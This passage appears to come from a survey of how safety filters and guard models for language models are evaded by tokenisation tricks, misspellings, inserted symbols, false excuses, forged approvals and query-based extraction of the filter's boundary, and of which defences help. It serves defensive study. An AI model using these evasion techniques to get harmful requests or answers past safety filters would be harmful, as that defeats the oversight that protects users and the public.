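Few developers can afford to repeat pre-training, so the results for an existing model matter more in practice. Steger and colleagues took Llama-1b, a one-billion-parameter model that Meta had pre-trained in the usual way, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 Language Game questions, each in ten random tokenisations. They then tested it on 500 questions, using both the canonical tokenisation and tokenisations drawn uniformly at random from all possible ones.

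| Fine-tuning | Splits per token | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| STOCHASTOK | 0.1 | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| STOCHASTOK | 1 | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| STOCHASTOK-UNI | 0.1 | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| STOCHASTOK-UNI | 1 | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| UNIFORM-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| UNIFORM-K | 1 | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| UNIFORM | varies | 92.8% | 98.8% |

The canonically fine-tuned model lost 29.8 percentage points of accuracy. Training with one split per token removed almost all of that loss under every scheme. Accuracy on canonical questions hardly changed, and with 500 questions a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. The fine-tuned model takes no more compute to run, but training takes more because each split adds a token, so one split per token can nearly double the length of a question.

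In the last row, the model did better on random tokenisations than on canonical ones, probably because of the letter puzzles, since smaller pieces make the letters of a word easier to count. Recognising a harmful request depends on the meaning of whole words, so smaller pieces would not help in the same way. The puzzle results may therefore overstate the benefit of training on varied tokenisations.

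They may also exaggerate the original weakness. When Zheng and colleagues gave random tokenisations to a larger, instruction-tuned Llama model, its score on CUTE, another set of spelling and letter tasks, fell 11.1 points from 68.0%. The comparison is rough, but a chat model may have less to gain from training on random tokenisations than the 29.8-point fall suggests.

### Examples in the prompt

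A developer can also put solved examples into the prompt without changing the weights. Steger and colleagues gave Llama-8b ten examples, each in one tokenisation. With canonical examples, accuracy on Language Game was 83.9% for canonical questions and 70.3% for randomly tokenised ones. With STOCHASTOK examples, these figures were 87.7% and 81.8%. The choice of sampler made little difference.

On six general benchmarks the gains were smaller, and the most fragmented examples sometimes lowered accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, UNIFORM examples raised accuracy for random tokenisations only from 63.0% to 63.8%, and lowered it for canonically tokenised questions from 68.3% to 62.3%. These tests used only ten examples, whereas fine-tuning used 100,000 tokenised questions.

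### Random and worst-case tokenisations

A test with random tokenisations measures average accuracy. If 1% of the tokenisations of every question led to a wrong answer, average accuracy would be 99%, but an attacker who could find one of them for each question would reduce accuracy to zero.

Steger and colleagues therefore also adapted the attack by Geh and colleagues to search for tokenisations that produce wrong answers, instead of ones that avoid refusals. It cut the accuracy of the canonically fine-tuned Llama-1b from 94% to 6.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four words. The model trained with UNIFORM-K still scored 69.6%, about 25 points lower than without the attack. The attack examines only a small part of the possible tokenisations, so a more thorough search might lower both figures.

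STOCHASTOK did almost as well as the uniform schemes on random tokenisations but fell behind them under attack. A tokenisation such as re + vol + ution, which STOCHASTOK never produces, has little effect on an average over many random draws, but an attacker can search for such tokenisations, on which the model has not been trained.

Steger and colleagues built two hybrids to test whether uniform sampling or wider coverage was responsible. One let STOCHASTOK cut a token directly into three pieces, which widened its coverage but left the bias in place. The other sampled uniformly, but only from tokenisations that STOCHASTOK could already reach. Wider coverage made the model more robust, while uniform sampling alone brought no significant improvement. The difference appeared only when the attack could move further from the canonical tokenisation or started from a random one. All the schemes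 performed equally well against the weakest version of the attack.

Results for the 50-million-parameter model suggest that UNIFORM-K's advantage over STOCHASTOK can be small. On CUTE, after canonical pre-training and fine-tuning with one split per token, accuracy under attack was 39% for STOCHASTOK and 43% for UNIFORM-K, against 7% for canonical fine-tuning. At a tenth of that split rate, STOCHASTOK scored 14% and UNIFORM-K 11%. When pre-training had also used varied tokenisations, at one split for every two tokens, the two schemes reached 68% and 71%. For this model, the amount of training on varied tokenisations mattered more than the choice of sampler.

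STOCHASTOK examples in the prompt also helped against the attack. The attack cut Llama-8b's accuracy from 83.8% to 18.8% with five canonical examples, and from 89.2% to 50.4% with STOCHASTOK examples.

### What the theorem establishes

Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how far an attack can move a model's output. If the attacker changes at most k tokens, the output moves on average by no more than

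γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d / (d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂ · √k

W is the table that turns tokens into vectors, ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs, and d is the length of each vector. C₁ and C₂ depend on the network's other weights. The theorem assumes a single-layer model, although even their 50-million-parameter model has eight layers. It also assumes that the vectors stay within fixed bounds and that the activation functions never enlarge the difference between two inputs.

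The proof represents each token as a column of zeros with a single 1. Replacing a token moves the 1 to another row, which changes that column by a distance of √2, so k replacements change the input by at most √(2k). The table W can multiply this difference by at most ‖W‖, and the rest of the network by at most (d / (d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂. Multiplying these three bounds gives γ, so an attacker who changes four times as many tokens only doubles γ.

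This argument has a gap because it compares the two sequences position by position. Splitting a token makes the sequence longer and shifts everything after it. If cats + sit + down becomes ca + ts + sit + down, the distance is 2, but the sequences differ at every position. The limit holds for replaced tokens, but extending it to retokenised text would need a further step.

The formula also has no term for the tokenisations used in training. Varied training can lower γ only by changing the weights, and the theorem does not show that this happens. The support comes from an experiment with the 1,000 most common English words, in which varied training made Llama-1b's representations of different tokenisations of the same word more similar, while canonical fine-tuning did not.

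### Refusals and guard models

It is not yet known whether training on varied tokenisations would protect refusals. The Llama models in these experiments were base versions without safety training, so they had no trained refusals for an attack to weaken. Steger and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only question answering, and they suggest text generation as a next step. They did not test guard models.

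Li and colleagues ran the closest test of refusals, training models to refuse harmful requests with edited spelling. Ordinary fine-tuning stopped these attacks in three of five model families, but it raised refusals of safe requests in those three by 19 to 61 percentage points. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did not reliably stop the attacks in any setting they tried. Training on varied tokenisations might also make models refuse more safe requests. Letter puzzles cannot test for this because every question has a right answer and none calls for a refusal.

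*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training guard models to give the same safety score to different paraphrases of an answer. After training, scores varied less and verdicts flipped less often, with no loss of accuracy on a standard safety benchmark. A developer could apply the same method to different tokenisations of one text, since they all have exactly the same meaning.

Random tokenisation can also serve as a defence without training the model. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) includes a defence that applies BPE-dropout to incoming requests. The attacker can then no longer choose the tokens, but the model receives non-canonical sequences that it may never have trained on. Since random tokenisations alone seemed to weaken refusals in Geh and colleagues' first experiment, canonical retokenisation looks safer for an ordinary model.

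### Models that read bytes

Some language models have no tokeniser and process text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. A given text has only one byte sequence under a fixed encoding standard, so an attacker has no alternative tokenisation to choose. The drawback is that byte sequences are longer than token sequences. The word *revolution* takes ten bytes but can be a single token. Sims and colleagues note that designers have found ways to shorten the sequences inside the model, but that these methods add complexity and the models still need substantially more computation than tokenised ones.

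Li and colleagues expect models without tokenisers to be less vulnerable to edited requests as well, but they did not test any such models. A model without a tokeniser would still receive a different byte sequence whenever someone added a space or a typo to a request, and it would have to learn to refuse the edited versions too.

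## Filters that read a text differently from the model they protect

Retokenisation and varied training both deal with text whose letters stay the same. Someone who can only type into a chat window can still change the letters, and a misspelt word may reach the filter as unfamiliar tokens. If the filter no longer recognises the word but the larger model behind it does, the request passes and the model answers it.

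### One typing error and two tokenisers

A typing error might turn the word *planet* into *splanet*. Two toy tokenisers share a vocabulary of every single letter and three longer tokens: planet, net and spla (from words like *splash* and *splatter*).

WordPiece, a tokenisation method used in many small classifiers, works from the left and always takes the longest token that fits. One tokeniser of this kind encodes *planet* as a single token but splits *splanet* into *spla* + *net*, so the token *planet* disappears. Byte-pair encoding's merges can produce similar splits.

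The other tokeniser gives each token a probability and picks the split with the highest product. With invented probabilities, the two main candidates compare as follows:

- **s + planet:** 0.03 × 0.002 = 0.00006
- **spla + net:** 0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

The first split is 600 times as probable, so this method, called Unigram, keeps "planet" as a token despite the error. A filter that has learned to react to that token would still react after Unigram tokenisation, but might not after longest-match tokenisation.

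Retokenisation undoes the attack by Geh and colleagues, which changes only the tokens. It has no effect on *splanet*, because spla + net is already the canonical tokenisation of the misspelt word. Anyone can type the misspelling, but a human reviewer can see it.

The mismatch also depends on how well each model reads words that have been split up, which larger models do better. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models school mathematics problems with every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, but from 58.9% to 24.0% for one with 0.6 billion. Many filters are smaller still. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's filter for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page), comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million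 parameters. The experiment tested mathematics rather than the detection of harmful requests, but both tasks require the model to understand the words.

An attacker's edit must confuse the filter but leave the model able to answer, so an attacker can also damage a text too much. Zhuo and colleagues tested inserting invisible characters between the letters of exam questions to stop students from pasting them into chatbots. Light insertion lowered the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 95.6% to 57.5%, and heavier insertion lowered it to 2.2%.

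Li, Wu and Liu measured the effect of about 520,000 single-character changes on four chat models' tendency to refuse. Every change altered the tokenisation, but only 13% to 25% of them, depending on the model, noticeably shifted that tendency.

### Token segmentation bias

*Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2025), first released in 2024 and later published at a machine-learning conference, calls this weakness in filters token segmentation bias. Extra characters split a word into smaller tokens, which changes the filter's internal representation of the text and its verdict. On 402 short offensive phrases, splitting words lowered the share flagged as unsafe by an average of 12% across four open guard models.

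They then tested 1,432 longer harmful responses, adding four commercial chat models prompted to act as judges. The table gives the share of responses each system flagged.

| System | Original text | Words split |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 81.3% | 64.6% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| ShieldLM | 78.4% | 40.0% |
| WildGuard | 93.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 97.7% |
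| Gemini | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Claude | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The open guard models flagged 83% of the original responses on average and 60% of the split ones. The commercial judges flagged at least as many split responses as original ones, and GPT-3.5 flagged more. Wei and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' training data included similar examples. The commercial models' larger size may also have helped, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

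An answer filter normally reads text written by the chat model rather than the attacker, so Wei and colleagues used the request to make the model add symbols to its answers. Across ten judges, the average share of answers flagged fell from 62.4% to 50.4%, and this time most of the commercial judges also missed more. This result is harder to interpret because the chat model wrote new answers when given the added instruction, and some may have been less harmful. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, a practice that Souly and colleagues had found misleading.

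Some later filters withstand the same symbols. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a filter that bases its verdict on a model's output probabilities instead of generated text. The symbols made harmful answers slightly easier for this filter to detect, while LlamaGuard remained unreliable. The new filter's developers ran this test themselves, and it was static.

### TokenBreak

In June 2025 the security company HiddenLayer published a study of filters that check incoming text. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, report that slight changes to the spelling of certain words got past many publicly available classifiers for prompt injection, toxic language and spam. The results followed the tokeniser:

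| Model family | Tokeniser | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | WordPiece | Yes |
| DistilBERT | WordPiece | Yes |
| RoBERTa | Byte-pair encoding | Yes |
| DeBERTa-v2 and v3 | Unigram | No |

The researchers also checked that the changes left the meaning intact. In three cases, a filter with byte-pair encoding caught the original prompt but let the altered one through, while the language model behind it treated both alike. None of the three led to a harmful output. Spam targets human readers, who can usually understand a misspelt word.

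Evans and colleagues say they could predict whether a filter would fail from its model family alone. The toy example shows why Unigram might help, but the evidence does not isolate the tokeniser's effect, because each family comes with one tokeniser and the families also differ in design and training. A cleaner test would train the same classifier twice, changing only the tokeniser.

A filter with a Unigram tokeniser can also fail. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) found that the software for Prompt Guard 2, which uses this kind of tokeniser, deletes spaces before tokenising the text, so the filter loses the word boundaries that the larger model still receives.

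### Guard models and judges under the same attacks

Studies of single attacks use different requests and thresholds, so they cannot show which kind of filter resists attacks best. Li, Huang and colleagues compared eight systems on the same material in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (October 2026). Two were guard models that they ran themselves, LlamaGuard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. Five were general chat models prompted to act as judges: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM. The last was Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI that generates no text. A developer gives it questions in advance, such as whether a message is a jailbreak attempt, and it returns a probability for each possible answer.

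The systems had four tasks: moderating requests, detecting injected instructions, choosing between a user's task and an attacker's, and detecting phishing emails. The attacks came in thirteen families with fifty variants. Each condition used 100 cases, except for some searches that used 50, and the study took 64,478 calls.

The moderation task included only Jev and the five chat models. The table gives their results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The last column is the share of previously stopped requests that got through under the most successful attack.

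| System | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Median time | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 0.7 s | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 4.6 s | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 3.9 s | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 11.1 s | 25% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 8.7 s | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 23.9 s | 15% |

The false-alarm rates are far above Anthropic's target of 0.1%, but the harmless requests came from a collection designed to resemble harmful ones. Jev has a low attack rate but also the most false alarms, so a fairer comparison would set each system's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate.

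The attack in the last column added a sentence that narrowed the request to a general explanation. Li, Huang and colleagues point out that letting such a message through may be correct, since a general explanation does little harm. They recorded whether the filter passed the message, not what a chat model would have answered. For Jev, all seven requests that passed did so with low confidence, so a service that sends uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer would have caught them.

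The other attacks on moderation did much less:

- **Commands and excuses.** Telling the judge to ignore its instructions, or giving a reason to allow the request, succeeded at most 6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra changed its decision on 7.5% of repeated requests with no attack at all, so even the 6% may be noise.
- **Translation and disguised characters.** Chinese translations got past all six systems at similar rates, between 8% and 14%. Jev let through up to 10% of requests in other encodings, but none with lookalike letters.
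- **Padding.** Surrounding the request with harmless text succeeded at most 5% of the time.
- **Forged approvals.** Text imitating the result of an earlier safety check never got a request past Jev, and succeeded at most 9% of the time against the chat models.

In the first run of the translation experiment, the model that translated the requests silently refused 43% of them, which made Jev look far more robust than the chat models. The gap disappeared once every request had a translation.

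Phishing detection reversed several of these results. Without any attack, Jev caught 62% of phishing emails, the GPT models 61% and 64%, the GLM models 77% to 81%, and LlamaGuard 3 52%. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged 10% of legitimate emails, while the others flagged at most 1%. Forged approvals now made Jev miss up to 29% of the emails it had caught without them, and GPT-6 Astra up to 33%.

LlamaGuard 3 had the worst result. Adding one sentence that claimed a harmless purpose made it miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught, or about 32 of 52. The same attack never worked on Jev, and a similar one raised the share of injected instructions that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%. Training a model specifically as a safety filter evidently does not make it robust in general. But LlamaGuard's training covers harmful content, not fraud, and phishing was the only task of its kind in the study.

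The study tested one version of Jev on single messages, and the phishing emails were all in English. With 100 cases per condition, differences of ten points could often be due to chance. The study did not isolate the effect of tokenisation, so it cannot confirm or refute the TokenBreak results. It does show that a filter can misclassify a text even when no words are split.

### Normalising the text before both readers

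A service can normalise every text, replacing variant characters with one agreed form, before the filter or the model receives it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, gives different numbers to letters that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic *a*, and includes invisible characters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) shows the kind of failure that normalisation could prevent, though in a detector of AI-written text and not a safety filter. Lookalike letters cut the detection rate from 100% to 59%, and adding more of them had little further effect.

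Normalisation also changes honest text:

- **Other scripts.** Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin lookalikes would garble Russian. A rule limited to words that mix alphabets would spare Russian, but it would catch μm, the symbol for a micrometre, which joins a Greek letter to a Latin one. Persian spelling uses an invisible character inside words.
- **Mathematics and code.** One standard form of Unicode normalisation turns 2⁵ into 25. Removing extra spaces breaks programs in Python, where indentation shows which lines belong together.
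- **Misspellings and names.** A spelling corrector helps someone who types *splanet* but may also "correct" an unusual surname.

*All You Need is "Love"* (2018) considered a more drastic defence for hate-speech detection, which was to delete all spaces so that attackers could not gain by moving them. This suits only classifiers that process text character by character, and it makes *now here* identical to *nowhere*.

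As with retokenisation, the model and the user must receive the same cleaned text that the filter checked. Wei and colleagues showed why when they had GPT-3.5 remove unnecessary symbols from a harmful answer before a judge saw it. GPT-3.5 turned the answer into a different, harmless sentence, which the judge passed, but the user would have received the harmful original.

Using a language model to clean heavily damaged text is also unreliable. When Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3 to remove the invisible characters from mathematics problems, 82.2% of its responses contained a correct clean version and 17.2% contained a faulty one. If both the filter and the model relied on such rewrites, the model would sometimes answer a question the user had not asked.

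Reserved markers separate the user's words from the rest of a conversation. A filter that checks for their exact spelling before tokenisation can miss altered text that the tokeniser then turns into a real marker. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) found that, without a defence, 27.3% of 16,415 altered spellings still produced a reserved token. Deleting anything that resembles a marker would hinder programmers, who sometimes need a model to read or repeat the markers while they fix chat software.

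An attacker who knows the rules can choose a change they don't cover. *Splanet* contains only ordinary Latin letters, so Unicode normalisation leaves it unchanged. Even a perfect spelling corrector would not undo paraphrases or translations.

### Flagging text that splits oddly

A filter can flag disguised text instead of repairing it. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) divide the number of characters in a text by its number of tokens. A 613-character passage of English took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a simple letter-substitution cipher took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. With thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser, the method separated ordinary English prompts from encoded ones with at least 99% accuracy and almost no computation.

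The method doesn't work directly on Chinese or Arabic, where ordinary text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokeniser to recognise and exempt text in these scripts, but they did not test disguised text in them. Source code, chemical names and web addresses may also split into short tokens, so the method could flag harmless text from programmers or chemists.

The encodings in this test altered whole prompts, but a small edit may barely change the average number of characters per token. In the toy example, spla + net averages 3.5 characters per token, well above the thresholds. Checking a few tokens at a time makes short disguised passages easier to find, but it also makes false alarms on ordinary names and abbreviations more likely.

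### Choosing the filter's tokeniser

HiddenLayer recommends filters with Unigram tokenisers. A company that already runs an affected filter cannot replace only the tokeniser, because the filter's model has learned the meaning of its existing tokens. The company has to adopt or train another model and measure the false alarms again. The new filter may make worse decisions than the old one about text in languages that its vocabulary covers poorly. If the new software deletes spaces, it may also make worse decisions about code and text with unusual spacing.

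An adaptive attacker can still look for spellings that confuse the new tokeniser. Unigram chooses the most probable split of the whole text, which often keeps a common word intact when stray letters are added but does not guarantee it for every edit. HiddenLayer tested only one kind of change.

### Giving the filter and the model the same reading

If the filter and the model share a tokeniser, both receive *splanet* as spla + net. Developers can arrange this by building the filter on a model from the same family and passing it the exact token sequence the protected model will process. An edit that makes the word unreadable to both gains the attacker little, because the model can't usefully answer a request it can't interpret.

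However, a filter and the model it protects may interpret the same tokens differently. In Geh and colleagues' tests, LlamaGuard shared Llama3's tokeniser but still missed more harmful requests in non-canonical form than in canonical form. The mathematics results suggest that a small filter may fail on a split that a larger model handles easily. A filter as capable as the protected model would narrow the gap, but it would need far more compute unless it read the model's internal state.

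A filter and a model that share a tokeniser can also share its faults. If the tokeniser cuts Basque into many small pieces, both may handle Basque badly, and an honest Basque speaker loses the benefit of a filter with better coverage of the language. An attacker can still keep the spelling unchanged and give a false purpose for the request, which worked on LlamaGuard 3 without any difference in tokenisation.

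### Checking the answer as well as the request

A filter on the model's answer can catch what the input filter missed, and it often has cleaner text to work with. Zheng and colleagues found that chat models tend to reply to misspelt requests in normal prose, so an answer about *splanets* will probably contain the word *planet*. In that case, the edit that got the request past the input filter does not hide the word from the output filter.

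This check may mishandle honest requests for unusual output. A teacher might ask for a story with its words split into syllables, such as *pen-guin*, for children learning to read. A service that normalises the answer would remove the hyphens, and one that blocks answers with many short tokens would withhold the whole story.

An adaptive attacker can ask the model to disguise its answer, as Wei and colleagues did. The answer only has to remain readable to the attacker, who can remove added symbols or reverse a code afterwards. A filter that processes the request and the answer together may detect the instruction to disguise the text, if it can interpret that instruction.

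Some filters, such as spam filters, have no model output to check, because a misspelt spam email does its harm when someone reads it. An injected instruction may cause a model to send a message or delete a file while its visible reply looks normal, so the service has to check the model's actions as well as its reply.

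## What yes-or-no answers reveal about a filter

Researchers prepared most of the misspellings and false excuses in those tests in advance. A patient attacker can instead choose each input based on the filter's earlier answers. Learning theory shows how much this helps when the filter's rule is simple. Experiments on image classifiers and chatbots give some idea of how far the theory applies to real systems.

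### A hidden number between 0 and 1

Suppose a filter receives numbers instead of text and blocks every number at or above a hidden threshold. An outsider can send any number between 0 and 1 and sees only whether it passes. If the threshold is 0.637, the outsider can close in on it by always sending the midpoint of the remaining range:

| Query | Number sent | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
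| 1 | 0.5 | allowed | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | blocked | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | allowed | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | blocked | 0.625 to 0.6875 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 0.6377 | blocked | 0.6367 to 0.6377 |

Each answer halves the range, so after ten answers it is 1/1,024 wide, or about 0.001. Ten more narrow it to less than a millionth. No method can guarantee a narrower range from ten yes-or-no answers, because they have only 1,024 possible combinations and so can distinguish at most 1,024 cases.

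Someone who sees the filter's decisions on random numbers learns far more slowly, because few of the numbers fall near the threshold. They would need about 2,000 of them to narrow the range to 0.001. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses the same example to show the value of choosing one's own queries. To reach an error of ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε random examples but only on the order of log(1/ε) chosen queries.

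### Rules with many dimensions

A real filter uses many features of a text. The simplest way to combine them is to compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as the linear probes that Anthropic runs inside its models do. An outsider has to learn all the weights and the threshold to copy such a rule.

*Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf, 2026) also summarises what ordinary computers need. For n features, the learner needs on the order of n · log(1/ε) chosen queries or n/ε random examples, where ε is now the share of inputs that the copy gets wrong. With 1,000 features and an error of 0.001, that is roughly 10,000 chosen queries or a million random examples, ignoring constant factors. The lower limit on chosen queries again comes from counting. There are roughly (1/ε)ⁿ noticeably different sets of weights, and no yes-or-no answer is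 guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain.

These savings depend on being free to invent queries. Suppose points are spaced around a circle and a straight line cuts off exactly one of them. A learner who may ask only about those points has to try them one by one, but a learner who may also ask about other points can close in on the line. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black and Larsen, 2025) starts from the problem that classifying n points can take on the order of n queries when the learner can't invent points. When it can, a method from *Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) needs a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of n multiplied by the number of dimensions.

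An attacker who writes text has some of this freedom. They can type anything, and a filter will classify gibberish that a human reviewer would send back. But they don't know which features the filter uses, and they can't write a sentence for every combination of feature values. Most guard models also have boundaries far more complicated than a straight line. The formulas therefore show how the number of queries needed to learn a boundary grows, but they can't be used to predict that number for a particular filter.

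Some rules are slow to learn even with invented queries. Wang and Dughmi give the example of a rule that singles out one narrow interval between 0 and 1. If the interval could be in any of 1,000 places, each miss eliminates only one, and the search may take almost 1,000 queries.

### Runs of identical answers

If the outsider in the threshold example sends 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90, and the filter blocks all ten, the outsider learns only that the threshold is no higher than 0.90. Ten well-chosen queries would have narrowed the range to 0.001.

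The less predictable an answer is, the more information it provides. An answer that was equally likely to be yes or no provides one bit. A refusal that the sender expected with 99% certainty provides log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, so it takes 69 such refusals to provide one bit.

Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) explain in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* that if only a share p of inputs falls on one side of the boundary, a learner needs about 1/p queries to find the first of them. They add that the learner doesn't need these queries if it already has a few examples from the rare side.

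Attackers need to find a harmful request that passes the filter. They have plenty of examples of allowed and blocked text, since a cake recipe passes and an openly harmful request usually doesn't, but the recipe is little help in finding one. If one rewording in a thousand gets through, they can expect to make about a thousand attempts before the first success, and the refusals reveal very little about what to change. A filter that misses few harmful requests is therefore also harder for attackers to learn from.

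### Noisy answers

A defender might try to confuse the learner by giving some wrong answers on purpose. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, calculate the effect on a search like the one above. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the number of queries grows by a factor of about

1 / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

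H(p) is the average information, in bits, that the learner loses per answer.

| Wrong answers | Factor | Queries instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 11 |
| 10% | 1.88 | 19 |
| 25% | 5.3 | 53 |
| 40% | 34 | 344 |

The learner also needs some extra queries to be confident of the result. At 50% the factor is infinite, but the filter would then be deciding at random.

This noise also blocks more honest requests. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests a day, a threshold of 0.7 blocked 500 honest requests and let 99,400 through. Reversing 1% of decisions at random would block 994 of those 99,400, roughly tripling the number of honest requests blocked, while the attacker would need only 9% more queries.

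### Attacks on image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers first showed how much a large neural network's final decisions reveal about it. The attacker tried to change a photograph so slightly that people would not notice but the classifier would name the wrong object. Earlier attacks on such networks mostly relied on the weights, the scores or a substitute model. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which needs only the final label. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually makes it more like the original photograph while keeping the label wrong.

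On ResNet-50, a widely used network, the Boundary Attack's final changes to images were about a third larger in squared size than those of the best attack with full access to the weights. Brendel and colleagues also used the Boundary Attack against two commercial classifiers, one for brands and one for celebrities.

The Boundary Attack's main drawback was the number of queries it needed. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it could take hundreds of thousands of updates to find a good result. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needed far fewer queries. The Boundary Attack discarded failed attempts, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack used both failures and successes to estimate which way the boundary faced. It made these queries close to the boundary, where both answers are likely and each one is therefore informative.

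Chen and colleagues point out that using fewer queries saves time and money and makes the attack harder to spot. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so even 300,000 queries would have taken less than three hours. A rate limit set for ordinary business customers evidently does not stop this kind of attack.

Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixels can, and changing one word can alter the meaning of a whole sentence. The Boundary Attack can start with any misclassified image, however different from the photograph, and move toward the photograph in small steps. An attacker who starts with any text that passes the filter, such as a cake recipe, may find no series of small steps from there to the request they wanted to make. Query counts from image research are therefore weak evidence of how many queries an attack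 on a language model's filter would need.

### Copying the safeguards of three chatbots

In November 2025, Yao, Xia and colleagues reported in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that they had copied the safeguards of ChatGPT and two Chinese systems, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to imitate how these systems respond to jailbreaks and injected instructions. The queries cost less than $85, not counting the researchers' own hardware. They claim a "rule matching rate" above 0.92.

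The researchers copied the behaviour of whole chat services, in which a refusal may come from a filter or from the chat model's own training. In the more successful version of the attack, they also got more than yes-or-no feedback by asking each chatbot to rate the copy's answers from 0 to 6 in half-point steps. A rating with thirteen possible values can carry up to 3.7 bits, and a filter that only allows or blocks would not provide such a rating. A chatbot's rating of an answer may also differ from what its provider's filter would do with it.

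The table compares LlamaGuard's harmfulness scores for answers from the original systems and from the copies. Lower scores mean safer answers.

| System | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, copy | Injections, original | Injections, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

The copies came fairly close to the originals on injected instructions. On jailbreaks, the copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT, so it failed to reproduce much of the protection. Another version of the attack learned only from the chatbots' ordinary answers, which is closer to what an outsider normally sees. Its copy of ChatGPT's jailbreak defences scored 0.279, hardly better than the 0.285 of an older copying method.

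The 0.92 figure comes from a different test, a set of single-choice questions about ethics and values. Two chatbots trained on similar text would probably agree on many of these questions even if neither had copied the other. Showing that copying made the difference would require comparing the result with Llama's agreement before the training.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the copies could tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. The copy of ChatGPT correctly classified 90% of the prompts in the jailbreak collection and caught 85% of the malicious ones. It did nearly as well on injected instructions after training only on jailbreaks, so it had not simply memorised its training prompts. These results show that the copy is a usable filter, but they don't show that it makes the same mistakes as ChatGPT, which are what an attacker is looking for.

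Even a high rate of agreement with the original filter would be weak evidence that a copy had reproduced its boundary. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test prompts are obviously harmless or obviously harmful, and 50 lie near the boundary. A copy that gets the obvious ones right and guesses on the rest will agree with the original about 97.5% of the time. Average scores can mislead in the same way, because two filters that each let through 20 of 100 harmful prompts may let through entirely different ones.

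A better test would use new prompts near the boundary and count how often the copy and the original disagree. For security, the most useful measure would be how often an input that gets past the copy also gets past the original. Yao and colleagues suggest that a copy would make later jailbreaks easier, but they did not test this. The study shows that outsiders can cheaply imitate part of a service's safety behaviour, but not that they can map a filter's boundary from yes-or-no answers.

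### Withholding scores and reasons

An attacker who can see the exact scores of a filter with a linear rule can quickly work out the rule. For example, if the score is 0.2a + 0.5b + 0.1, where a and b are features, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The first score is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, so three queries are enough. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, note that d features take d + 1 queries when the service returns exact confidence values, but about 2d · log(1/ε) when it returns only the label, where ε is the error. For 1,000 features and an error of 0.001, withholding the scores raises the number of queries from 1,001 to about 14,000, using natural logarithms.

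Withholding scores does little harm to honest users. Someone whose chemistry homework the filter has blocked gains almost nothing from knowing that the homework scored 0.74. Auditors need the scores, though, because to compare two filters they must set the thresholds to produce the same false-alarm rate. A company can give auditors a separate connection that returns scores, under a confidentiality contract.

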